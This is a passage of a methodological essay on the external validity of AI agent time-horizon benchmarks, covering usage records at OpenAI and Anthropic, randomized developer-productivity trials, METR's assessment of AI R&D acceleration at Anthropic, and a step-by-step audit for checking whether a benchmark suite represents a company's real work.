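Anthropic's own figures are also inconclusive. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, where "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The index behind these figures weights tasks by how long they take people, and some of its ratings come from Claude itself. Because it measures the share of work Claude leads, an agent could score 26% while often failing at tasks of any given length. Naam criticizes Anthropic for not publishing data as detailed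 as OpenAI's.

**Whose time the estimates represent.** OpenAI describes task length only as the estimated time a human would take. METR's times come from people who are new to the code. If OpenAI's classifier estimates the time for a researcher who already knows the project, the two horizons are not directly comparable.

In the test on METR's own repository, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, or 64 to 93 minutes longer. At those ratios, a task that takes an insider 12 minutes would take a newcomer between 1 and 3.6 hours, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to between twofold and sevenfold. If newcomers instead need a fixed 64 to 93 extra minutes, the gap would be about fourfold or fivefold. Familiarity with the project matters so much here because the 80% horizon is short, and learning a project can take far longer than a 12-minute repair. If the classifier's estimates were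 already for newcomers, none of this correction would apply.

Records of real work may apply stricter criteria for success than benchmarks do. METR's agents work without help, but they start with complete instructions. A researcher may start with a rough request and plan to add details later. If adding them counts as an intervention, the task no longer counts as an unassisted success, even if the agent would have finished it had the first message included them. Researchers may also reject working code that a benchmark's tests would accept, which can shorten the measured time horizon several-fold.

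**Impossible tasks.** The last objection Naam lists is that some real tasks are impossible. An agent may lack access to a machine it needs, or a researcher may ask it to make an idea work when the idea turns out to be wrong. Benchmark developers try to remove such tasks.

A moderate number of impossible tasks would make the measured 80% horizon much shorter. Suppose a fifth of the tasks in each of OpenAI's bands were impossible. The October success rates on the possible tasks would then be 57.5% and 43.75%, instead of 46% and 35%. By the same method as before, the 50% horizon would rise from 2.2 to about 4.1 hours, and the 80% horizon from 16 to 44 minutes. If the impossible tasks were counted, an agent that completed every task that was possible would still score only 80%, so it could never have a meaningful 90% horizon.

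This table shows how the ratio for OpenAI would change if each correction were made alone:

| Assumption | Gap at 80% success |
|---|---|
| Naam's calculation | 33 |
| The average session used a model two months older | 23 |
| A fifth of the tasks were impossible | 12 |
| Insiders' times, and newcomers need 64 to 93 minutes more | 4 to 5 |
| Insiders' times, and newcomers need 5 to 18 times as long | 2 to 7 |

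Several of these together could remove nearly the whole gap. But there is no published evidence that a fifth of the tasks were impossible, or that the classifier estimated insiders' times. Selection could also make the gap look smaller than it really is, since researchers probably do much of the work they don't trust to an agent themselves.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) supports the view that real work still needs people. It finds that some parts of AI research and development are becoming automated but that humans remain involved. The agreement between the two companies' ratios is weaker evidence than it looks, because both predictions came from the same ECI conversion. An error in that conversion would shift both ratios in the same direction.

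### How much of the gap reflects poor external validity

The answer depends on how someone wants to use METR's horizon. A research manager who wants to know which jobs an agent will finish alone cares about all of her own tasks, including those that are impossible or lack context, and she probably estimates their length from her team's experience. If she assumed that an agent with an 80% horizon of six hours would reliably finish a six-hour job, OpenAI's records suggest she would be badly wrong, whatever the reason for the failures.

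To compare ability, both horizons must be based on the same kind of human time and on tasks that a capable person could complete. On that basis, the gap is probably much smaller than 33-fold. At 50% success, where the internal data are more reliable, a 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks is about 18 times the 2.2-hour horizon from OpenAI's records. If OpenAI's time estimates were for insiders and newcomers needed 64 to 93 minutes more, the ratio would fall to about 11 or 12. If newcomers needed five times as long, it would be less than four.

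METR's horizons most likely overstate how long a task agents can complete in this kind of work by a factor of between two and twelve, after allowing for differences in how people measure the tasks. This roughly fits the METR researcher's guess that horizons on most other software tasks are within a factor of ten. The range is a judgement without error bars, because the largest correction depends on whose time OpenAI's classifier was estimating.

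Naam has weaker evidence for his claim that agents are improving much more slowly in real work. His comparison uses the 80% horizon, which can nearly double when one success rate changes by three percentage points. At 50% success, OpenAI's records suggest a doubling time of about five months, compared with the 3.6 months that Faisal reported for METR's newer measurements. Over the seven months from March to October, the horizon would grow 2.6 times at the slower rate and 3.9 times at the faster one. Changes in what researchers delegate could explain this difference or hide a larger one.

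OpenAI could settle much of this by having both insiders and newcomers attempt a random sample of the tasks its researchers delegated, including those with uncertain outcomes. Their results would show which tasks were possible and how long each took. Rerunning old and new agents on the same sample would separate improvements in the agents from changes in what people ask them to do.

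## Trials and assessments of how much AI speeds up whole projects

Usage records can't show how long the same work would have taken without AI. Researchers can measure this with a trial that randomly decides when people may use AI. This removes much of the selection bias in usage records, because developers can't save AI for the jobs that suit it best. A trial tests whether people finish sooner when they may use AI, whereas METR's suite tests whether an agent can finish a task alone.

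### METR's trial with the tools of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* describes a randomized trial with 16 developers. They listed real issues from open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each of 246 issues. When AI was allowed, developers could choose any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers reported how long each issue took, including any changes after review.

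Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. The raw difference was 34%, but METR adjusted it because the issues in the AI group happened to be slightly harder. Before starting, the developers expected AI to shorten the work by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a time saving of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%.

METR examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew the code very well, and the projects were large and complex. The AI was also unreliable and didn't use unwritten knowledge about the project. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. The slowdown was larger on issues they knew better. METR cautions against relying on any single piece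 of evidence, because the trial was too small to test the explanations separately.

This slowdown is consistent with the benchmark results of the time. The issues took people who knew the code two hours on average. If newcomers were slower by the same ratios as in METR's own repository, they would need at least ten hours, far longer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon.

Strict quality standards also reduced the time AI could save. METR estimated in its 2025 regrading that fixing an agent's patch takes more than half as long as doing the whole issue. That leaves about 36 minutes to write instructions, wait for the agent and work out what is wrong with the result before using AI takes longer than working without it.

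AI helped much more in an earlier trial with a self-contained task. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers wrote a simple web server in JavaScript, and those with GitHub Copilot finished 56% faster. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 21% to 89% for this speedup and reports that the programmers underestimated it, guessing about 35%. The two trials used different tools and people, so the type of task may explain only part of the difference. But a small program with ready-made tests is much closer to a benchmark task than an issue in a ten-year-old project is.

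Results from larger company trials fall in between. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes a trial with 4,867 developers at three companies, in which AI raised productivity by 26% on average but did little for senior developers who knew their codebase. Such trials often measure productivity by counting completed pull requests, and METR points out that developers can raise that number by splitting the same work into smaller pull requests.

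### Developers who won't work without AI

METR (2026) reported in February on a second trial, which had started in August 2025 with newer tools. The trial covered more than 800 tasks and included many smaller and younger projects.

| Developers | Tools | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same developers | Late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
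| 47 new developers | Late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates suggest a speed-up, but neither rules out a small slowdown. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing from the trial. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

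Suppose a developer at the invoicing company has ten jobs that would each take her two hours without AI. AI would shorten six of them by 10% and the other four by 80%, so she would finish all ten in 12.4 hours instead of 20, a saving of 38%. If she keeps the four jobs that AI would shorten by 80% out of the trial, the trial will measure a saving of only 10%.

Other problems arose after the coin flip. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Some developers let an agent work on one task while they did another, and then had trouble saying how long each had taken. METR concluded that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much faster. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states more firmly that newer models "cause material acceleration". The intervals alone don't establish that, but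 what participants told METR supports it.

If the first trial's average also applies to the returning developers, their time with AI fell from 119% to 82% of their time without it, a drop of about a third. Meanwhile, the leading models' time horizons rose from about one hour to between two and five hours. Better benchmark results therefore came with more help on real work, but the reduction in working time was small compared with the growth in horizons. This rough comparison is only an illustration, because it covers ten developers and the tasks differed between trials.

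METR is considering several new designs. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from holding tasks back, but the tasks would no longer be their own work. Allowing AI for all of one person's tasks and none of another's would also help, but even more people might refuse to take part. Shorter trials with higher pay might keep more developers, at a higher cost. The first trial took about 490 hours of developers' time, which comes to roughly $74,000 at $150 an hour.

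The main advantage of these trials over benchmarks is that they count the time people spend prompting, checking and repairing, in work they wanted to do anyway. However, the developers stayed in charge throughout, so the results can't show what an agent would achieve alone. METR also didn't time whole projects. It asked developers in the first trial to choose issues of at most two hours or divide longer ones, and it left out work other than programming. Early-2025 tools were already old by the time of the second trial, and most other relevant experiments are even older.

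### Studies of teams

Some studies from 2026 follow teams after they adopt agents, which captures more of a project than studying separate issues does. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) compares software repositories before and after adoption and separates out those that had already used AI. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) examines Microsoft's rollout of two such tools in early 2026. Before-and-after comparisons can include recent tools and large numbers of people, but they must separate the effect of AI from that of other changes. For example, a team might adopt agents just as it starts a new product, when it would have written more code anyway.

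Faster coding can also shift the delay to reviewers. The title of *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company's "2x" mandate, suggests this. Suppose the invoicing company's reviewers can check 20 changes a week. If the other developers start writing 40 instead of 20, each may truthfully report working twice as fast, while the company still releases 20 a week. A trial that times individual developers could miss this.

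### From task success to project speed

A time horizon doesn't reveal how much of a project agents can speed up. If agents speed up a share f of the hours by a factor of s and leave the rest unchanged, the whole project speeds up by:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If agents make the tasks that take up 40% of a project's time five times faster, the project takes 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68 of its original time, so it is about 1.5 times faster. Even if agents did those tasks instantly, the project would be only about 1.7 times faster (1/0.6). For a larger speedup, agents would have to help with the other 60%, which might be meetings, design and waiting for a client.

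The gain on a single task also depends on who would otherwise do it. Suppose an agent has a four-hour horizon and succeeds half the time on a task that would take a newcomer four hours. A developer needs 30 minutes to instruct the agent and check its work, and does the task by hand if the agent fails. Delegating would take the newcomer an expected 30 minutes plus half of four hours, or 2.5 hours, which is 1.6 times faster than working by hand. A maintainer might do the same task by hand in 24 minutes. Delegating would take her an expected 30 minutes plus half of 24, or 42 minutes. She would save time only if instructing and checking took less than 12 minutes.

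People also take on different work when AI makes it faster. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. For example, a dashboard that takes one hour with AI instead of 20 without it is a 20-fold speed-up, but nobody would have spent 20 hours on it. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) call work where the speed-up greatly exceeds the gain in value "Cadillac tasks". Even the lower figures may be too high, since METR's own staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group.

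Counting code has similar problems. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company reported that each engineer was producing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but it added that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In a July note, METR's Kwa (2026) tried to convert the number into a speed-up for researchers, using a standard economic formula:

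output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa guesses was half. If they produce eight times as much code and no more of anything else, their output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The earlier formula would allow at most a twofold gain, even if coding were instant. Kwa's formula allows more because extra code can partly replace other work. For example, a researcher can run several quick experiments instead of thinking at length about which one to run.

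Kwa argues that some replacement must be happening, because code output could at most have doubled if every piece of code required a fixed amount of other work that AI didn't speed up. But that argument depends on the new code being as useful as the old. In METR's first trial, developers who could use AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for the same kind of task. Adjusting for those extra lines lowers Kwa's estimate to about 2. His own central guess is 2.5, and he notes that some colleagues disagree.

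### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It covers the development of Anthropic's models, a much larger project than any in the trials. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on training compute, staffing and AI use. A passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* also lists benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

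METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by a factor closer to 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

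METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, so AI alone would make progress about 1.8 times as fast. METR couldn't measure this share because Anthropic had no comparison group working without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check that judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. METR could list the kinds of evidence it had seen, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, but could not publish the evidence itself. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing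 power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

The assessment also has a problem with external validity. Anthropic's research is real long-horizon work, but METR measured the results of that research mainly with benchmarks, some of which are nearly saturated. AI may help Anthropic most with the research that raises benchmark scores, for example by building more training tasks that a program can grade. In that case, the models' usefulness in other work could be growing more slowly than the index.

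If the estimate is right, Anthropic's researchers must have become much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that progress comes from both better algorithms and larger training runs. If algorithms had supplied half of the earlier progress and AI sped up only that half, algorithmic progress would have to triple in speed for total progress to double (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If that matters as much as their labour and grows no faster than before, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes nine times as much effective labour (9^0.5 = 3). Cotra puts the required increase in labour at four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten because faster research uses up the easier discoveries sooner.

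Kwa uses a slightly different formula, in which a 3.5-fold gain in researchers' output doubles the pace of research. Under his formula, tripling the pace, as in the example, takes a 7.4-fold gain in output instead of a ninefold one. The two estimates are closer than they look, because Kwa doesn't count larger training runs as a separate source of progress. Neither formula has been tested at speed-ups this large, so the estimates are more useful as a warning against equating a project's speed-up with that of its workers. An invoicing company needs little computing power for experiments, but its developers still have to wait for accountants to answer their questions.

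## How an evaluator can check that a suite represents the work

Trials and assessments like these take months, and each covers particular people using particular tools. A company that already has benchmark scores can find out more cheaply how far they apply to its own work, by comparing the suite with a random sample of that work. This kind of representativeness audit has nine steps:

1. State the claim and the target population.
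2. List real tasks from tickets, repositories, calendars and logs.
3. Draw a random sample from the list.
4. Have at least two people label the suite and the sample for the same features.
5. Compare the two to see how much of the work the suite covers.
6. Reweight the suite's results to match the work.
7. Calculate the best and worst possible results on the work the suite leaves out.
8. Test the predictions on fresh real tasks.
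9. Report the limits beside the score.

### Representative design and content validity

Psychologists faced the same problem long before AI agents existed. Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, complained that experimenters took care to test enough people but showed them very few situations. In a 1918 study, for example, 63 judges guessed the intelligence of 12 children from photographs. Adding more judges would not have shown whether the result held for other faces.

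Brunswik's alternative, "representative design", was to sample situations from a person's normal surroundings. In one of his studies, an observer stopped a student during her daily routine and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. Brunswik thought that sampling situations well might matter more than sampling people well, because situations probably differ more than people do. Likewise, an evaluator who runs dozens of models thousands of times on similar bug reports learns little about the work, even though they learn a lot about the models.

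In educational testing, content validity is how well a test's content represents everything the test is meant to measure. *Validity evidence based on test content* (Sireci and Faulkner-Bond, 2014) describes evidence based on test content as one of five forms of validity evidence in the American testing standards. Such evidence isn't enough by itself, because a suite can contain the right mix of tasks and still grade them with tests that check the wrong thing. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick) objects to treating content validity as a separate kind of validity that could substitute for the others.

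Few developers of language model benchmarks sample their tasks the way Brunswik wanted. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Only 17.1% used random sampling for any of their tasks, and even those samples often came from sources such as collections of research papers rather than records of people's work. Another 12.3% used only convenience sampling, which means taking whatever data are easy to get, and a further 27.0% used it in part. About half of the benchmarks (53.4%) came with some evidence of construct validity, but that evidence could concern things other than sampling. Bean and colleagues did not count how many developers justified their sampling, and the share could be much lower.

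### Defining, listing and sampling the work

"The agent is good at software work" is too vague to check. The invoicing company could instead ask, "What share of the tasks our developers took on last year could the agent complete alone, to the standard our reviewers apply?" This question specifies whose work counts, over what period, how much help the agent gets and what success means. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) reports that Brunswik conceded he had never precisely defined the population of situations in his own study. If the company leaves its population of tasks vague, someone can later decide to exclude the awkward ones.

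No single source records all the work. Tickets omit jobs that nobody wrote down, repositories omit the time developers spent deciding that no code was needed, and calendars don't show what was settled in meetings. The sources also overlap. A dispute about rounding might appear as one ticket, three code changes and two meetings, and the evaluator has to merge these into one task to avoid counting it six times.

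For work that leaves no trace, the company can copy Brunswik and ask developers at random moments what they are doing. A random moment is more likely to fall within a long task, so this method samples work in proportion to hours, while drawing from a list of tasks gives each task the same chance regardless of length. If a developer finishes nine one-hour fixes and one 31-hour redesign in a week, the redesign is 10% of her tasks but 78% of her hours. Either count can be right, depending on the claim, but the company should choose before it sees any results. The example below counts tasks.

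The company then draws perhaps 200 tasks at random, including ones that developers abandoned. If a kind of work makes up half the total, the estimate of its share has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. A kind that makes up 1% has a 13% chance of not appearing in the sample (0.99²⁰⁰). If some rare tasks matter a lot, such as recovering lost invoices, the company can draw extra ones and give each less weight in the averages.

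### Labelling the tasks

The raters label every task in both the suite and the sample for the same features, such as how clear the instructions are, whether other people have to be involved and whether mistakes can be undone. METR's 16 messiness factors are a reasonable starting list. The raters work independently and don't know how the agent did on the tasks.

*Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) suggests recording four things about a benchmark: the activity, the conditions in which the agent works, what the work has to leave for the next person, and which part of that the score measures. The last two are easy to confuse. In one task from the software benchmark APEX-SWE, the agent has to upload a list of users to a storage service. Six tests check that its script runs and puts a non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the file with the original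 list. Hua and colleagues examined the tests for all 25 public tasks in the same category and found 13 tasks in which an agent could change the source data and still pass. A rater who read only the instructions would conclude that these tasks test careful record-keeping.

Two raters who guess will sometimes agree by chance. Bean and colleagues corrected for this with the Brennan–Prediger kappa:

κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

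Here P is the share of tasks on which the raters agree and k is the number of possible labels. A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. With three labels and 85% agreement, κ is about 0.78. The expert reviewers in *Measuring what Matters* averaged only 0.52. They were less consistent on how realistic a benchmark's tasks were and how its developers had sampled them, and an audit needs similar judgements. The company should therefore test its labels on a few dozen tasks first. If its raters still can't agree on whether the suite contains anything like a particular task, the cautious choice is to treat that task as uncovered.

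### Comparing coverage

Suppose the company now has a suite of 200 tasks, and the raters have sorted the suite and the sample into three kinds. The numbers are invented.

| Kind of task | Share of the work | Share of the suite | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear coding tasks | 35% | 90% | 80% |
| Tasks with unclear requirements | 15% | 10% | 50% |
| Everything else, such as choosing a design or settling a dispute | 50% | None | Unknown |

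The suite covers half of the work. Counting categories would put coverage at 67%, because the suite includes two of the three kinds of work. Wang and colleagues counted categories this way for their 43 agent benchmarks. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* instead weights coverage by how many people work in the relevant occupations. A single company can get an even better estimate by weighting each kind of task by its share of the company's own work.

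A suite needs to match how often features occur together, as well as how often each one occurs. Suppose that 20% of a company's tasks have unclear requirements and also need a colleague's approval, while the rest have neither feature. A suite could include each feature in 20% of its tasks but never put both in the same task. Agents tested on that suite would never have to find out what a colleague wants before asking her to approve their work. Brunswik made a similar criticism of experiments that varied each feature separately and so broke up combinations found in real life.

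### Reweighting the results

The agent's average on the suite is 77% (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50%). But clear coding tasks make up only 70% of the work the suite covers (35 of 50 percentage points), and unclear tasks make up 30%. With these weights, the agent's expected success rate on the covered work is 71% (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50%).

This calculation assumes that the suite's unclear tasks are about as hard as the company's unclear tasks. If the company's are much vaguer, 71% is too high, and no choice of weights will correct it. Reweighting also makes the result less precise, because it depends more on the suite's 20 unclear tasks. The margin of error rises from about 6 to about 8 percentage points.

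Nguyen and Fithian point out that choosing weights essentially means choosing which distribution of tasks to average over. METR's own weights give a family of 16 similar tasks four times as much influence as a family with a single task, but they aren't based on how common such tasks are in real work. METR would need a survey of software work to base them on that.

### Bounding what is missing

The suite provides no results for the other half of the company's work. If the agent failed all of it, its success rate on all the work would be 35.5% (0.35 × 80% + 0.15 × 50%). If it completed all of it, the rate would be 85.5%. For any number of kinds of task, the bounds are:

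lowest = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

highest = lowest + u

In this notation, w is the share of the work that a tested kind makes up, p is the agent's success rate on that kind, and u is the share of the work that is untested. The bounds are always u apart, which is 50 percentage points here.

Adding more tasks of the kinds already in the suite can't narrow this distance, because the same amount of work stays untested and nobody learns anything more about it. With 200 tasks in the suite, random error widens the range to about 32–89%. If the company added 2,000 more tasks of the same kinds and the success rates stayed the same, the range would shrink towards 35.5–85.5% but never get narrower than that.

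Testing the agent on 30 tasks from the untested half would help far more. If it completed 12 of 30 chosen at random, the estimate for all the work would be 55.5% (35.5% + 0.5 × 40%), with a 95% interval of about 46% to 65%. That range is much narrower than before, although it ignores the uncertainty in the shares of work.

The company could also narrow the bounds by making assumptions. If it is confident that the agent won't do better at settling disputes and choosing designs than at clear coding, it can replace the 100% in the best case with 80%, which lowers the upper bound to 75.5%. It should report this bound separately, because it relies on a judgement about the agent, not a test result.

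The same reasoning leaves a time horizon even less certain. Suppose that half of the real tasks at every length are unlike anything in the suite. However well the agent does on the covered tasks, its overall success rate at every length is at most 50% if it fails all the uncovered ones and at least 50% if it completes them all. These bounds are therefore consistent with any 50% horizon, or with none.

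### Testing the predictions and reporting the limits

To test the reweighted prediction of 71%, the company records it, then draws 60 new tasks of the two covered kinds from work that arrives after the audit. The agent attempts them, and the company's usual reviewers judge the results. About 43 successes would match the prediction, and anything from 34 to 51 would be consistent with it, given the margins of error. If the agent completed only 30, that would probably mean that the company's clear or unclear tasks differ from the suite's in some way the labels missed, or that its reviewers are stricter than the suite's tests. The tasks need to be new because a model may have seen older ones in training, and the evaluator might have adjusted the labels to fit them.

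Benchmark developers rarely compare their benchmarks with a more realistic setting. Bean and colleagues' reviewers recorded such a comparison for only 23 benchmarks, about 5%. The published figure of 31.2% appears to include another 119 benchmarks that the reviewers considered realistic in themselves.

Logs of the agent's work can help explain a failed prediction. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separates two inferences from a score, either of which can be wrong: that it reflects the agent's ability, and that this ability will be useful in practice. As an example of the first being wrong, the paper cites a bug in the scoring of METR's HCAST tasks that led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the logs show that the invoicing company's agent failed because it lacked a password, the company should fix the test.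 If they show that it failed because it never asked which customers were complaining, the suite was too easy.

The company can then report that the agent completed 77% of the suite, that it should complete about 71% of the work the suite resembles, and that its success rate on all the work could be from 35.5% to 85.5%. Hua and colleagues propose a one-page record for such limits and a rule for sorting them. If the score ignores a requirement that the task or the benchmark's own claim includes, as in the storage task, that is an evaluation gap, and the developer should add a test or narrow the claim. If the requirement comes only from the wider workplace, it is a scope boundary. The score is still valid for the benchmark's claim, but the report should state where that claim ends.

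### The five validity questions

Of the five questions on their checklist, Nguyen and Fithian assume favourable answers to the first three and test only the last two. An audit mainly addresses the first:

| Question | What the audit contributes |
|---|---|
| Do the tasks represent real ones, so that solving them shows the ability we care about? | Most of an answer, if the predictions also hold on fresh tasks |
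| Are one number for a task's difficulty and one for an agent's ability enough to describe success? | A hint, if different agents are best at different kinds of work |
| Does human time mean the same thing across tasks, and have people measured it well? | Nothing, unless the evaluator also times people |
| Does human time predict which tasks agents find hard? | Nothing directly |
| Do equal jumps in horizon represent equal gains? | Nothing |

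A representative suite could still produce a misleading time horizon if the time people need for the company's tasks barely predicted whether a model would succeed at them. The company could then trust the average success rate from its audit but should not convert that rate into a horizon in hours.

### Obstacles

**Private data.** Tickets contain customers' details, and detailed logs amount to surveillance of employees. A company can handle its own records more easily than an outside evaluator such as METR can. Dhami and colleagues describe a possible compromise by the psychologist Kenneth Hammond, who built artificial cases with the same statistical properties as real ones. For software, companies could publish how often each combination of task features occurs, and an evaluator could write new tasks in those proportions. This keeps the tickets private, but the new tasks will preserve only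 the features that the companies recorded.

An evaluator needs to know how long tasks take people to estimate a time horizon, though not to audit success rates. These times are hard to get for months-long work. Old records are little help, because a ticket that was open for three months may contain nine hours of work. Having people repeat the task is hardly practical, since four attempts at a 160-hour task would cost about $32,000 by Lee's figures. In his note for METR, Kwa adds that most months-long tasks require collaboration. An evaluator would have to time a whole team and then decide whether a task that takes five people a month counts as one month or five.

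Some results of software work appear late. For example, nobody can tell in the week after a redesign whether it will make next year's tax change easy. An evaluator should treat such outcomes as unknown, even if the suite contains similar tasks. If a fifth of the covered work were like this, the untested share would rise from 50% to 60%, and the bounds would be 60 percentage points apart. The company could update the bounds a year later, but by then it would probably be using a different agent.

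If agents take over much of the clear coding, developers will spend more time on other things. Suppose clear coding falls from 35% to 25% of the company's tasks and unclear tasks rise from 15% to 25%. The same agent's expected success rate on the covered work then drops from 71% to 65%. The company could keep one fixed sample to compare agents over time and draw a new one each year to describe its current work. It also has to decide whether the target population still includes tasks that agents already do. It does if the claim is about all the work the company needs done, but not if it is only about the work left for developers.

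### What an audit costs compared with a field evaluation

Most steps in an audit are cheap, but testing the predictions costs more. Suppose the company needs 60 hours to list and merge its tasks, and two raters each spend ten minutes on every one of the 400 tasks in the suite and the sample. That comes to about 190 hours, or $29,000 at the $150 an hour that METR paid in its first trial. If preparing and reviewing each of the 60 fresh tasks used to test the predictions takes five hours, that adds 300 hours and $45,000. On these guesses, the whole audit would take about 490 hours, as much time as the developers spent on the issues in METR's first trial. METR's assessment of Anthropic took more than twice as long, about 1,100 hours of staff time.

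The labels also stay useful longer than a trial's results. The company can reuse them for every new model until its work changes, whereas it would have to repeat a trial with new tools and with developers who may refuse to work without AI. Kirgis and colleagues say that examining logs also costs far less than running more evaluations.

Only a field evaluation can measure whether an agent saves anyone time, or what happens when a real accountant gets tired of its questions, so an audit can't replace one.

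The company can save money by doing the cheap steps first, because the bounds may already settle its decision. If it requires a 90% success rate across all its work before letting the agent work alone, the upper bound of 85.5% makes it very unlikely that the agent qualifies, and the company can stop there. If 30% is enough, the lower bound of 35.5% probably suffices. If it needs 60%, the decision depends on the untested half of the work, and the company should spend its money on testing the agent there.
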